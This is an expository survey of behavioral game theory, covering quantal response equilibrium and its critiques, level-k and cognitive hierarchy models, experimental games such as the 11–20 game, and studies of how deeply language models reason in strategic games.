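Row players followed their own payoffs almost completely, while Column players came fairly close to the Nash prediction. All the departures from Nash equilibrium in the two asymmetric games are in the direction QRE predicts.

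It is less clear that the subjects were in any equilibrium. They played once and had no chance to learn how often Column players choose Left. In the 320-cent game, a Row player who treated Column's choice as a coin toss would value Top at 180 cents and Bottom at 60, and could pick Top without any equilibrium reasoning. Models that combine noise with a limited depth of reasoning start from the assumption that some players treat their opponent's choice as random.

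In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber had subjects repeatedly play the game with the prize of 9. Row played Up about 64 percent of the time and Column played Left about 24 percent of the time. Both numbers again differ from Nash equilibrium in the predicted direction, but no single β produces both. Given Column's play, Up was better by 1.4, so choosing it 64 percent of the time implies a β of about 0.4. Given Row's play, Left was worse by only 0.28, so choosing it 24 percent of the time implies a β of about 4. In Goeree and Holt's 320-cent game, by contrast, Row's choices imply a β about six times as large as Column's.

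The three experimenters also quadrupled every payoff. Under the logit rule this is the same as quadrupling β, so if β is 1 in the original game, Row should go from playing Up 89 percent of the time to 74 percent, and Column from playing Left 31 percent of the time to 13 percent. In the experiment Row went from 64 to 59 percent, and Column stayed at about 25 percent. People seem to respond much less to the scale of payoffs than the logit rule implies. Changing the rule does not fully solve this, because no quantal response rule can ignore both the scale of payoffs and constants added to them. With two actions, such a rule could depend only on which action is better, so its choice probabilities would have to jump when the ranking changed.

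Risk aversion may explain part of the misfit. If Row values a payoff of 9 only three times as much as a payoff of 1, the logit prediction for Up at β = 1 falls from 0.89 to 0.66, close to what Row did. But the prediction for Left rises to 0.42, further from what Column did. In a later study of asymmetric matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with identical, independent disturbances but could fit the data after adding risk aversion.

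Goeree and colleagues describe two games besides matching pennies in which logit QRE with β = 0.4 fits behavior well. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 10, R = 8, P = 3.5 and S = 0, it predicts 22 percent cooperation. Subjects who kept changing partners still cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time in the second half of the experiment. In a battle of the sexes, two players earn something only if they choose different actions, one of which pays 6 and the other 2. Each player chooses the lower-paying action 25 percent of the time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium and 39 percent of the time in the logit QRE. Subjects chose it 37 percent of the time.

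Noise can also overturn the prediction of backward induction. In the centipede game, two players, A and B, take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing sum of money or pass. A can take $4 and leave B $1, or pass. B can then take $8 and leave A $2, or pass, after which A can take $16. Under backward induction, A takes the $4 at once. But if B passes with probability r, A can expect 2(1 − r) + 16r dollars from waiting one round, which exceeds 4 when r is above one seventh. A should then pass, even if A never makes mistakes. In an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, fewer than 10 percent of players took the money at the first opportunity.

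### Can QRE fit any data?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit in a single game may not be evidence for QRE. They proved that for any finite game and any pattern of play in which every action has positive probability, some disturbances with mean zero make the pattern a QRE. This holds even if the disturbances must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action, but not if they must meet both conditions.

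For example, suppose a player chooses between two actions worth 1 and 2. The better action has no disturbance, and the worse one has a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The player then chooses the worse action 90 percent of the time, because it appears to be worth 3. A different disturbance can produce any other percentage.

Researchers who apply QRE almost always assume disturbances that are both independent and identically distributed, which rules out this construction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an earlier draft of the criticism by putting conditions directly on the choice probabilities:

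- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- An action becomes more likely if its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

Data can contradict these conditions. In the worked example, they require Row to play Up more than half the time and Column to play Left between 10 and 50 percent of the time. The pairs of p and q that meet both requirements form a rectangle covering a fifth of the square of all possible pairs. The conditions are much less restrictive in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where they allow any rate of cooperation below one half.

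So the strength of the reply depends on the game. Haile and colleagues point to a game with three actions per player from McKelvey and Palfrey's own article. Once β passes a certain level, logit QRE predicts that players almost never choose one of the actions, but it allows nearly any split between the other two, provided the Nash action is at least as common as the other. A good fit in that game is therefore weak evidence for the logit rule. Haile and colleagues also doubt that disturbances are always independent, since two similar actions may well share the same errors.

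They recommend testing QRE across games, holding the distribution of disturbances fixed. With two actions, QRE then implies that if an action's advantage grows from one game to the next, players will choose it at least as often. QRE fails this test in the quadrupled matching pennies game. Given how Column actually played, Up's advantage grew from 1.4 to about 6.3, but Row played Up slightly less often.

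Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. One set of disturbances was enough to explain how behaviour changed with payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people name prices and whoever names the lower price earns a bonus. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution in auctions, and Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong found that such a distribution did poorly across the games they studied. Most researchers estimate a new β for each treatment. QRE is therefore better at explaining the direction in which people depart from Nash equilibrium than at predicting how large the departures will be in a new game.

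### Players who differ in precision

A single β may fit badly because people differ. *Homogeneity Bias* criticises the usual practice of estimating one β from a pool of subjects, since a large population should contain people with different error rates. Suppose half of a population chooses at random and the other half always takes the better of two actions. Together they choose the better action 75 percent of the time, however large its advantage. An analyst who fits one β will get 1.1 when the advantage is 1 and 0.27 when it is 4, and may wrongly conclude that people become less precise as the stakes rise.

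Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, let each player draw a β from a distribution that everyone knows. Players know their own β and respond to the average behaviour the distribution produces in others. They proved that an equilibrium exists in every finite game. It reduces to ordinary QRE when everyone has the same β.

Rogers and colleagues also studied players who underestimate the precision of others, for example because they cannot imagine anyone more skilled than themselves. Such players know how a person with any given β would behave, but underestimate how many people have a high β. In the experiments, the different versions fitted about equally well in most games. Rogers and colleagues found significant evidence that people differ in precision and, in some games, that they underestimate the precision of others.

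### Rankings in place of a formula

Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, objects to the beliefs in QRE more than to the noise. To play a Nash equilibrium in the worked example, Row has to find two probabilities that are best responses to each other. To play a QRE, Row must also know how noisy Column is and how noisy Column thinks Row is. A player who cannot work out the Nash equilibrium is unlikely to work out the QRE. The objection is strong for people playing a game for the first time, but weaker for people who have played often enough to see how others behave, because they can respond to the frequencies they have observed without calculating them.

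M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis introduced in 2018, asks less of players. It has two conditions:

- Players choose actions more often if they believe them to have higher expected payoffs.
- Their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the others' actual behaviour does.

Beliefs can therefore be wrong and differ from person to person, as long as the errors do not change the ranking. There is no β to estimate, and the prediction is a region instead of a point.

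In the worked example, Up has the higher expected payoff for Row whenever Row expects Left more than 10 percent of the time, so the prediction is the same whether Row expects 15 percent or 90 percent. Right has the higher expected payoff for Column whenever Column expects Up more than half the time. The only region that satisfies both conditions has p between 0.5 and 1 and q between 0.1 and 0.5, the same rectangle as under regular QRE, with the Nash equilibrium at one corner. The observed frequencies of 64 and 24 percent lie inside it, but so would 95 and 45 percent, so M equilibrium is little help to someone who needs a precise forecast. Its predictions become more precise in larger games, because the region's share of all possible behaviour shrinks exponentially as players and actions are added.

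### Correlated play, learning agents and large games

QRE assumes that players' errors are independent, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual action probabilities. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops this assumption. It starts from Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take. The probability distribution over combinations is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by disobeying.

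In correlated QRE, players may obey a recommendation even when disobeying would bring a small gain, up to a limit called the slack. Many distributions usually satisfy these relaxed conditions, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Exactly one distribution has the highest entropy for any given slacks. At least one distribution is always allowed, because every Nash equilibrium meets the conditions. Two allowed distributions cannot tie for the highest entropy, because their mixture would also be allowed and would have higher entropy.

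Zhao and colleagues compared correlated QRE with logit QRE on data from twelve two-by-two games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with people. They also compared the two on 201,600 decisions they collected from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Correlated QRE was closer to the human data and, overall, to the data from pairs of AI models. It also did better in all 56 comparisons in three-player games. Logit QRE did better in games between people and AI models, for which the researchers had constructed the joint data by multiplying the two sides' separate frequencies.

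The model fits better partly because it is more flexible. Its main version has a separate slack for every action of every player, while logit QRE has at most one β per player. In a two-by-two game that makes four slacks, and three numbers are enough to describe any joint distribution. A fairer test would estimate the slacks in one game and use them to predict another, much as Haile and colleagues proposed for QRE.

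Researchers who train artificial agents use QRE because it is smooth. An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of its payoffs. If it estimates two actions at 1 and 1.01, an error of 0.02 can reverse its best response, but changes its logit choice probabilities at β = 1 by only half a percentage point. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine noisy responses with risk aversion and prove that the resulting policies change only gradually with the estimates. In their tests, agents trained this way did about as well as Nash-based agents when paired with copies of themselves, and much better with unfamiliar partners.

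Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, studies typical noisy play in very large zero-sum games with random payoffs. Each player has a temperature, 1/β, and the two can differ. One player, the leader, chooses a mixed strategy noisily, allowing for the responder's noisy reply. Taking the responder's temperature to zero, and then the leader's, gives the Nash value of the game. With suitable default policies, QRE is a special case.

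The calculation gives averages over all games of this kind without solving individual games. At zero temperature, if both players have the same large number of actions, each uses only about half of them in equilibrium. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, including a step that nobody has rigorously justified for these games, so Ichikawa presents the results as conditional on that step. Simulations of moderately large games agree closely with the formulas.

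## Players who reason only a few steps ahead

In level-k models, each player assumes the others have reasoned fewer steps ahead and chooses the best response to that belief. The simplest such player assumes the opponent is equally likely to make either choice, as Row players may have done in the 320-cent matching pennies game. These models assume exact best responses but not correct beliefs, while QRE assumes the reverse.

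### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call it the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest.

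In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed 67, and a higher guess makes no sense. A player who expects the others to see this should guess no more than 44, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0.

A level-k player stops partway. Level 0 does not reason strategically, and modellers usually assume that it picks a number at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player believes that all the others are level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that all the others are level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. (These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

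### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-3 player in this scheme is certain that everyone else is level 2, which is a strange thing for a careful reasoner to believe. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let players expect a mixture. Someone who reasons k steps knows how common the shallower reasoners are relative to one another, but ignores the possibility that anyone else reasons k steps or more. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts:

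f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. The ratio of f(k) to f(k − 1) is τ/k, so each further step is harder to reach than the one before. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the strain each step puts on working memory.

With τ = 1.5, the guesses come out as follows:

1. A one-step player expects only random guesses and names 33.3.
2. A two-step player expects random and one-step players in the ratio 1 to 1.5, or 40 and 60 percent. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the guess is 26.7.
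3. A three-step player expects 28 percent random, 41 percent one-step and 31 percent two-step players. The expected average is 35.9, and the guess is 23.9.

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Guesses across the whole population in the hierarchy average 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. As players reason more steps ahead, their guesses approach this number because their beliefs about the population become more accurate. In the level-k model, guesses approach 0 instead, so a level-4 player who meets this population guesses far too low.

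In experiments, the average guess is typically between 20 and 35. It moves towards 0 if the same group plays repeatedly. Camerer and colleagues chose the τ that best reproduced the average guess in each of 24 data sets. These estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The article's introduction calls 1.61 the median, but its own table shows that this is the mean.) They vary a good deal between groups:

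| Group | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

τ was chosen to match each average guess, so that match is only weak evidence for the model. With the same τ, the model also came fairly close to the spread of guesses, which is stronger evidence because the spread was not used to estimate τ.

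The model predicts behavior less well in the two-person version of the game. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose to another guess. Anyone who reasons even one step should choose 0, which means 78 percent of players if τ = 1.5. People choose 0 more often in pairs than in groups of three, but far less often than the model predicts. At a community college in Pasadena, 24 people playing in pairs chose 54 on average. Many people apparently fail to find a best response even when it doesn't depend on what the opponent will do.

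### Why entry games look like equilibrium

People who are far from equilibrium in the guessing game are often close to it in a market-entry game, where many players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for a fraction d of them. Entrants earn 1 if the market is not overcrowded and 0 if it is, and staying out earns ½. In equilibrium, the fraction that enters is about d. In experiments, entry rises steadily with d, even though the players cannot communicate and have had no chance to learn. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of the early results that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic".

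The cognitive hierarchy model explains this without assuming that firms coordinate. Suppose τ = 1.5, there are very many firms, and the market has room for 30 percent of them. Zero-step players enter half the time. One-step players expect half of the others to enter, which is too many, so they stay out. Two-step players expect 40 percent of the others to choose at random and 60 percent to stay out. They therefore expect 20 percent to enter, which leaves room, so they enter. Three-step players expect too many others to enter and stay out, as does everyone above them. In total, 36 percent of firms enter.

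| Room in the market | Predicted entry |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 89% |

Players who reason more steps act as if they moved after the shallower players and could see their choices, and they partly correct any excess or shortfall in entry. The correction is incomplete because zero-step players enter half the time whatever the demand. This leaves slightly too much entry in small markets and too little in large ones, the same bias found in experiments. Plain level-k predicts entry less well. Each level believes that all the others make the same choice, so it does the opposite of the level below, and total entry jumps once at d = ½ instead of rising gradually. In the experiment that Camerer and colleagues fitted, however, the best-fitting τ was 0.73, about half the value they recommend for general use.

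Entry games reward players for doing the opposite of what others do, so a few steps of reasoning bring the group close to equilibrium. When players gain by matching each other, those who reason further follow the errors of those who reason less. Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran ran both kinds of pricing game, each with equilibrium prices of 11 for some players and 14 for others. When players earned more by pricing high while others priced low, the median prices were exactly 11 and 14. When they earned more by matching the others, the medians were 21 and 22.5. The hierarchy with τ = 1.5 gives 11 and 14 in the first game and 21 and 26 in the second. To get these numbers, Camerer and colleagues had to assume that players forget to correct for inflation and that one-step players expect all the others to name the same random price.

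The size of the group can matter too. Suppose each player chooses between a safe action, which always pays 0.4, and a risky joint project, which pays 1 if everyone chooses it and nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing the project is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing safe. A one-step player, who assumes that others choose at random, expects ½ from the project when there is one opponent and therefore chooses it. With two opponents, the same player expects only ¼ and plays safe. Players who reason further make the same choices, so about 89 percent of all players choose the project in pairs, and about 89 percent play safe in groups of three. Experiments have found that larger groups end up in the worse equilibrium more often.

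Camerer and colleagues also estimated τ separately in 60 entry and matrix games. The median was 1.55, and half the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. When they estimated τ on four sets of games and predicted the fifth, the fit was only slightly worse than when they used the fifth set's own data. Subjects who chose the best response to the hierarchy's forecasts would have gained between 17 and 71 percent of the largest possible increase in earnings. The range for Nash equilibrium was −4 to 39 percent, so in one set of games a subject would have earned less by relying on it. The hierarchy predicted badly in three games where many people chose the Nash action even though no number of steps leads to it.

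### The 11–20 game

The guessing game measures depth of reasoning imprecisely, because a guess of 30 could come from one step, two steps or no reasoning. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a clearer test in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

Asking for 20 is the obvious choice for a player who does not think about the opponent. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so each request corresponds to a number of steps of reasoning. The starting point makes little difference, because a level-1 player also asks for 19 against an opponent who picks at random. Against that opponent, 19 has an expected payoff of 19 + 20/10 = 21, more than any other request.

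In equilibrium, players randomize so that every request they use is worth 20 on average. They ask for 20 with probability 5 percent, 19 with 10 percent, 18 with 15 percent, 17 with 20 percent, and 16 and 15 with 25 percent each. Of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 subjects, 74 percent asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium, and only 7 percent asked for 15 or 16. Most people therefore seem to take between one and three steps of reasoning.

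Researchers have since varied the rules to see whether models of this behaviour carry over to new versions of the game. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses people's choices in 1,480 versions, with different ranges, bonuses and rules for earning the bonus. Almost every participant made only one request, so the data can be used to test forecasts for a population but not to tell whether an individual reasons to the same depth each time.

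### Choosing how far to think

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta proposed in 2016 that players choose how many steps to reason, rather than having a fixed number, and continue as long as the next step seems worth the effort. Suppose the first three steps of the 11–20 game require effort that a player values at 5, 15 and 40 shekels. A correct further step earns the bonus of 20 shekels but gives up one, a net gain of 19, so the player stops after two steps. If the bonus were 80, the net gain would be 79 and the player would take the third step too.

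The player's request also depends on how capable they think the opponent is. Someone who has worked out three steps but expects the opponent to take only one should ask for 18, the best response to 19. If the opponent seems at least as capable, the player uses all three steps and asks for 17. A shallow choice can therefore come from a low opinion of the opponent as well as from limited ability. In Alaoui and Penta's experiments with a modified 11–20 game, subjects made lower requests when the bonus was larger and when they faced opponents they had reason to think more sophisticated.

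Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Camerer and colleagues found that τ roughly doubled when one guessing game's stakes rose from $1 to $4 a round, though only 14 people played for the higher amount. People also choose lower numbers in the guessing game when told that their opponents are language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the two opponents were early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and both had guessed 50. Subjects who chose 0 because they expected perfect reasoning were wrong about their opponents, but their choice still shows that depth of reasoning depends on beliefs.

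### Level 0 and the stability of levels

A level-k model's predictions depend on how level-0 players behave, which theorists have to assume. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, point out that with no restriction on level 0 the model has no testable content, because anyone can set level 0 equal to the observed choices and obtain a perfect fit. In auctions with resale, level-k fits bids much better than Nash equilibrium if level 0 bids at random, but the two theories make the same predictions if level 0 bids its true value. In hide-and-seek games, the model fits well only if level 0 is drawn to the more conspicuous locations.

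Georganas and colleagues then tested whether a person's level is a lasting trait. They had 116 students play four "undercutting" games and six guessing games. In an undercutting game, two players pick whole numbers, and the main way to win $10 is to pick exactly one less than the opponent. As in the 11–20 game, each level, up to a limit, corresponds to a different number.

The guessing games were harder. In one, a player chooses a number between 100 and 500 and tries to get as close as possible to 0.7 times the opponent's number. The opponent chooses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's number. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose 600, the middle of the opponent's range, and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects the opponent to choose 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of the player's range, and guesses 273.

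The researchers assigned every subject a level in every game and checked how often it stayed the same:

| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Someone's level in one undercutting game helps predict their level in another, but not how they will play the guessing games. The correlation between levels in the two families of games was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.56). Ranking people instead of assigning them exact levels did not improve the predictions. Tests of intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions from people's eyes also mostly failed to predict levels.

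It is doubtful that the subjects in the guessing games were reasoning in steps at all. Only 14 percent of their guesses matched the exact prediction of any level or of Nash equilibrium. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did, behaviour hardly changed, and very few subjects chose that guess. The standard statistical method also tends to classify people as level 1 even when their choices are random, because level-1 players lose little by straying from their best guess.

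Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford had earlier run similar guessing games and found exact matches in 49 percent of choices. Their subjects read longer instructions and had to pass a test on finding best responses. This training may have helped people understand the game and then reason as they naturally would, or it may have taught them to think in the way the model describes. Comparing two separate experiments cannot settle this. Georganas and colleagues favour the view that step-by-step reasoning is one rule of thumb among several, which only some games and instructions bring out.

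The model could still predict the behaviour of a whole population if the share of players at each level stayed the same from game to game, even if different people made up each share. But the shares were not very stable in the guessing games either, where the proportion of level-0 players ranged from 1 to 43 percent.

### A test on 93,460 choices

Most of these experiments used a few games that theorists had picked because they were interesting. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, instead used a computer to generate 1,208 two-player games with two actions per player. They counted each game twice, for a total of 2,416, because it looks different to each player. The 4,673 participants made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end,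 so the data show how people play a game for the first time.

To judge the theories, the researchers first trained a neural network to predict from the eight payoffs how many people would choose each action. The network uses no theory of behaviour, but its accuracy shows how much of people's play the payoffs can explain. A theory's "completeness" is its improvement over random guessing divided by the network's improvement. The mean squared error is 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a model in which players are level 1, respond noisily and dislike risk. That model therefore achieves (0.0875 − 0.0218)/(0.0875 − 0.0073), or 82 percent of the network's improvement. The researchers average this figure with the same calculation for R², the share of variance explained, which also gives 82 percent here.

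| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
| The same, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 96% |
| The same, with the mix of levels also varying by game | 97% |

The preprint, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), gave 24 percent for Nash equilibrium, and the other figures did not change. Even 22 percent overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices. Its squared error was larger than that of random guessing, because it often predicts that everyone will choose one action when people are divided. The researchers therefore scored it on R² alone.

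The results are less favourable to limited depth than they first appear. A version of QRE in the preprint's supplement, with risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise, also reaches 86 percent, or 95 percent if its noise can vary by game. Once players are noisy and expect others to be noisy, it makes almost no difference whether their reasoning stops after two steps or continues to an equilibrium. This may be partly due to the choice of games. When each player has only two actions, a third or fourth step can change little, and the researchers left out games like matching pennies that have no equilibrium in definite actions.

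The precision β with which people respond to their own payoffs varies most from game to game. In the level-2 model, it averages 9.3, while the precision people attribute to others averages only 1.1. People therefore act as if their opponents were much more erratic than themselves. Letting the levels vary as well adds just one percentage point.

To find out what makes people less precise, Zhu and colleagues regressed the estimated β on features of the payoffs and combined the useful ones into a complexity index. A game scores as easier if an equilibrium is the best outcome for both players. It scores as harder if it takes more steps of reasoning to solve, if the player's payoffs vary widely, or if the player's highest possible payoff is large compared with the opponent's.

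Another feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how much a player has to weigh one action's advantages against the other's. Suppose action A pays 17 or 30, depending on the opponent, and action B pays 34 or 15. B is better by 17 in the first case and A is better by 15 in the second, an average difference of 16. But their average payoffs differ by only 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 16 − 1 = 15. If one action were better in both cases, the excess dissimilarity would be 0.

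The index explains about a third of the variation in β. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their choices, though both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. Researchers using QRE usually have to estimate a new β in every experiment, and the index partly fixes this weakness by giving a rough estimate from the payoffs alone. It is not yet known whether the index works for larger games or higher stakes, since the most anyone could win here was 50 cents.

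### How deeply language models reason

Researchers now put language models through the same games, partly because they hope to use the models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. The models usually reason further than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a comparison in which models guessed about 18 in the beauty contest and people about 37. Gavin Kader and Dongwoo Lee found that models trained to reason took about three steps in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, while people take fewer than two.

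These figures do not show how many steps ahead the models could reason. The answers may also have been in a model's training data, since decades of papers discuss these games. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore alters three known games and introduces a new one. In each game, every depth of reasoning up to at least nine steps leads to a different action. Some earlier tests lacked this property. In one bargaining game, the best response to a claim is to ask for everything that is left, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

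The new game places five players in a ring. Each player asks for a number up to 20 and earns a large bonus for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or a small bonus for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. The best responses run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so a model cannot find them by subtracting the same amount each time.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the depth. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action:

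| Game | Depth described: Sonnet | Depth described: other three | Past moves only: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 88–91% | 80–91% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 87–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum | 49% | 83–88% | 0–3% |

When the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, three of the models could usually reason through up to ten steps, whereas experiments with people have found about four at most. Memorization does not easily explain these models' success in the unfamiliar ring game. Sonnet scored low because it stopped one step short against deeper opponents, though it calculated the best responses it took correctly. In every game, at least 91 percent of its answers were within one level of the target.

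Working out the opponent's depth from past moves was much harder. The models often reasoned several steps too far against an opponent who was not reasoning at all. When the right answer in a game was the most extreme action, they often made the level-0 choice instead. They did better in trials where they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet, for example, was right in 40 percent of these trials and 19 percent of the others, but it reasoned this way only 6 percent of the time.

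Alaoui and Penta's theory implies that players should revise their depth of reasoning as they learn about their opponents, and there is some evidence that language models do this poorly. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People start by contributing about half their money and gradually reduce that amount. The models' contributions stayed steady or rose, and did not drop in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that each model has a level of reasoning that depends on its size and the type of game and stays the same between rounds.

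That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. People's contributions fall partly because they stop cooperating when others do, which has little to do with depth of reasoning. All of Teo's models also come from one older family, and in a benchmark of 25 models that Teo cites, models did defect in the last round of a finite game.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) measured adaptation more directly by having people and six language models play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. One program repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The models beat this program by an average of 4.5 wins, and people beat it by 2. The other program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People beat this one by 6.4 wins, but the models lost to it by 6.4. The models seem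 to have applied a fixed pattern that happened to suit one opponent and not the other. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may adapt better.

People in a group also differ in how many steps ahead they reason, while copies of one model tend to reason alike. Teo found that changing a model's settings could reproduce some of the spread in people's choices, but not the mixture of reasoning behind it. Researchers can instead give each copy different instructions and weight the copies so that their combined choices resemble people's. This method can also match people's choices for the wrong reasons. For comparison, *General Social Agents* (2025) includes mixtures of personas that are not based on any theory. In its mixture of historical figures for the 11–20 game, Julius Caesar has 89 percent of the weight.

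## Players with a wrong model of the game or of each other

A level-k player is wrong about how far others reason. But level-k models mainly describe people who are new to a game, and experience should correct many of their mistakes. Other models describe experienced players who respond optimally to their beliefs and still keep making the same mistake. These models must include a reason why the players' observations never correct the mistake.

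### Mistakes about choices nobody makes

Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player chooses a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. Players can still be wrong about how others would respond in situations that never arise, because they never see any play that contradicts those beliefs.

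Suppose two business partners earn 1 each as long as neither calls in an arbitrator. If either does, the arbitrator, who does not know which partner called, awards 3 to one and nothing to the other. Each partner believes the arbitrator would favour the other, so neither calls, and they never find out which of them is wrong.

This cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, because both partners would correctly predict the arbitrator's decision. If the arbitrator favours the first partner with probability r, the partners expect 3r and 3(1 − r) from a call. These add up to 3, so at least one partner expects 1.5 or more and would call. In the self-confirming equilibrium, a single call would reveal the mistake, but a partner who expects to lose 1 by calling has no reason to call.

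### Learning only averages

In *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, Jehiel (2005) assumes that players group situations into analogy classes and learn only how others behave on average in each class. They act as if others behaved in this average way in every situation in the class. In equilibrium, players have the averages right, and each player chooses a best response to them.

Suppose people play two games equally often. They know which game they are in, but the records of past play don't show which game was played. In the first game, action A always yields 3, while B yields 4 if the other player chooses A and 0 if the other chooses B. In the second game, A and B swap roles.

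In one equilibrium, everyone plays A in the first game and B in the second, so each action appears half the time in the combined records. A player who expects this mixture in the first game values B at 2 and chooses A, which gives a certain 3. But the other player always chooses A in that game, so B would give 4. The player can't discover the mistake from their own payoffs, because A gives 3 as expected.

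In other cases, payoffs would give the mistake away. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, analyses a game in which one player chooses L or R and the opponent, having seen the choice, answers l or r. With these numbers for the first player's payoffs, R is always worth 1:

| | Opponent answers l | Opponent answers r |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4 | 0 |
| **R** | 1 | 1 |

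The opponent always answers L with r and R with l, so L actually yields 0. But the first player knows only how often the opponent plays l and r overall. If the player always chose R, the opponent would always play l, and L would seem to be worth 4. If the player always chose L, the opponent would always play r, and R would seem better. In equilibrium the player chooses L 75 percent of the time, so the opponent plays r 75 percent of the time and both actions seem to be worth 1.

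This player expects L to pay 4 a quarter of the time, but it never does. *Paying attention to payoffs in analogy-based learning* rules out such cases by also requiring the player's beliefs to fit the distribution of their own payoffs, though some wrong stereotypes still meet this requirement.

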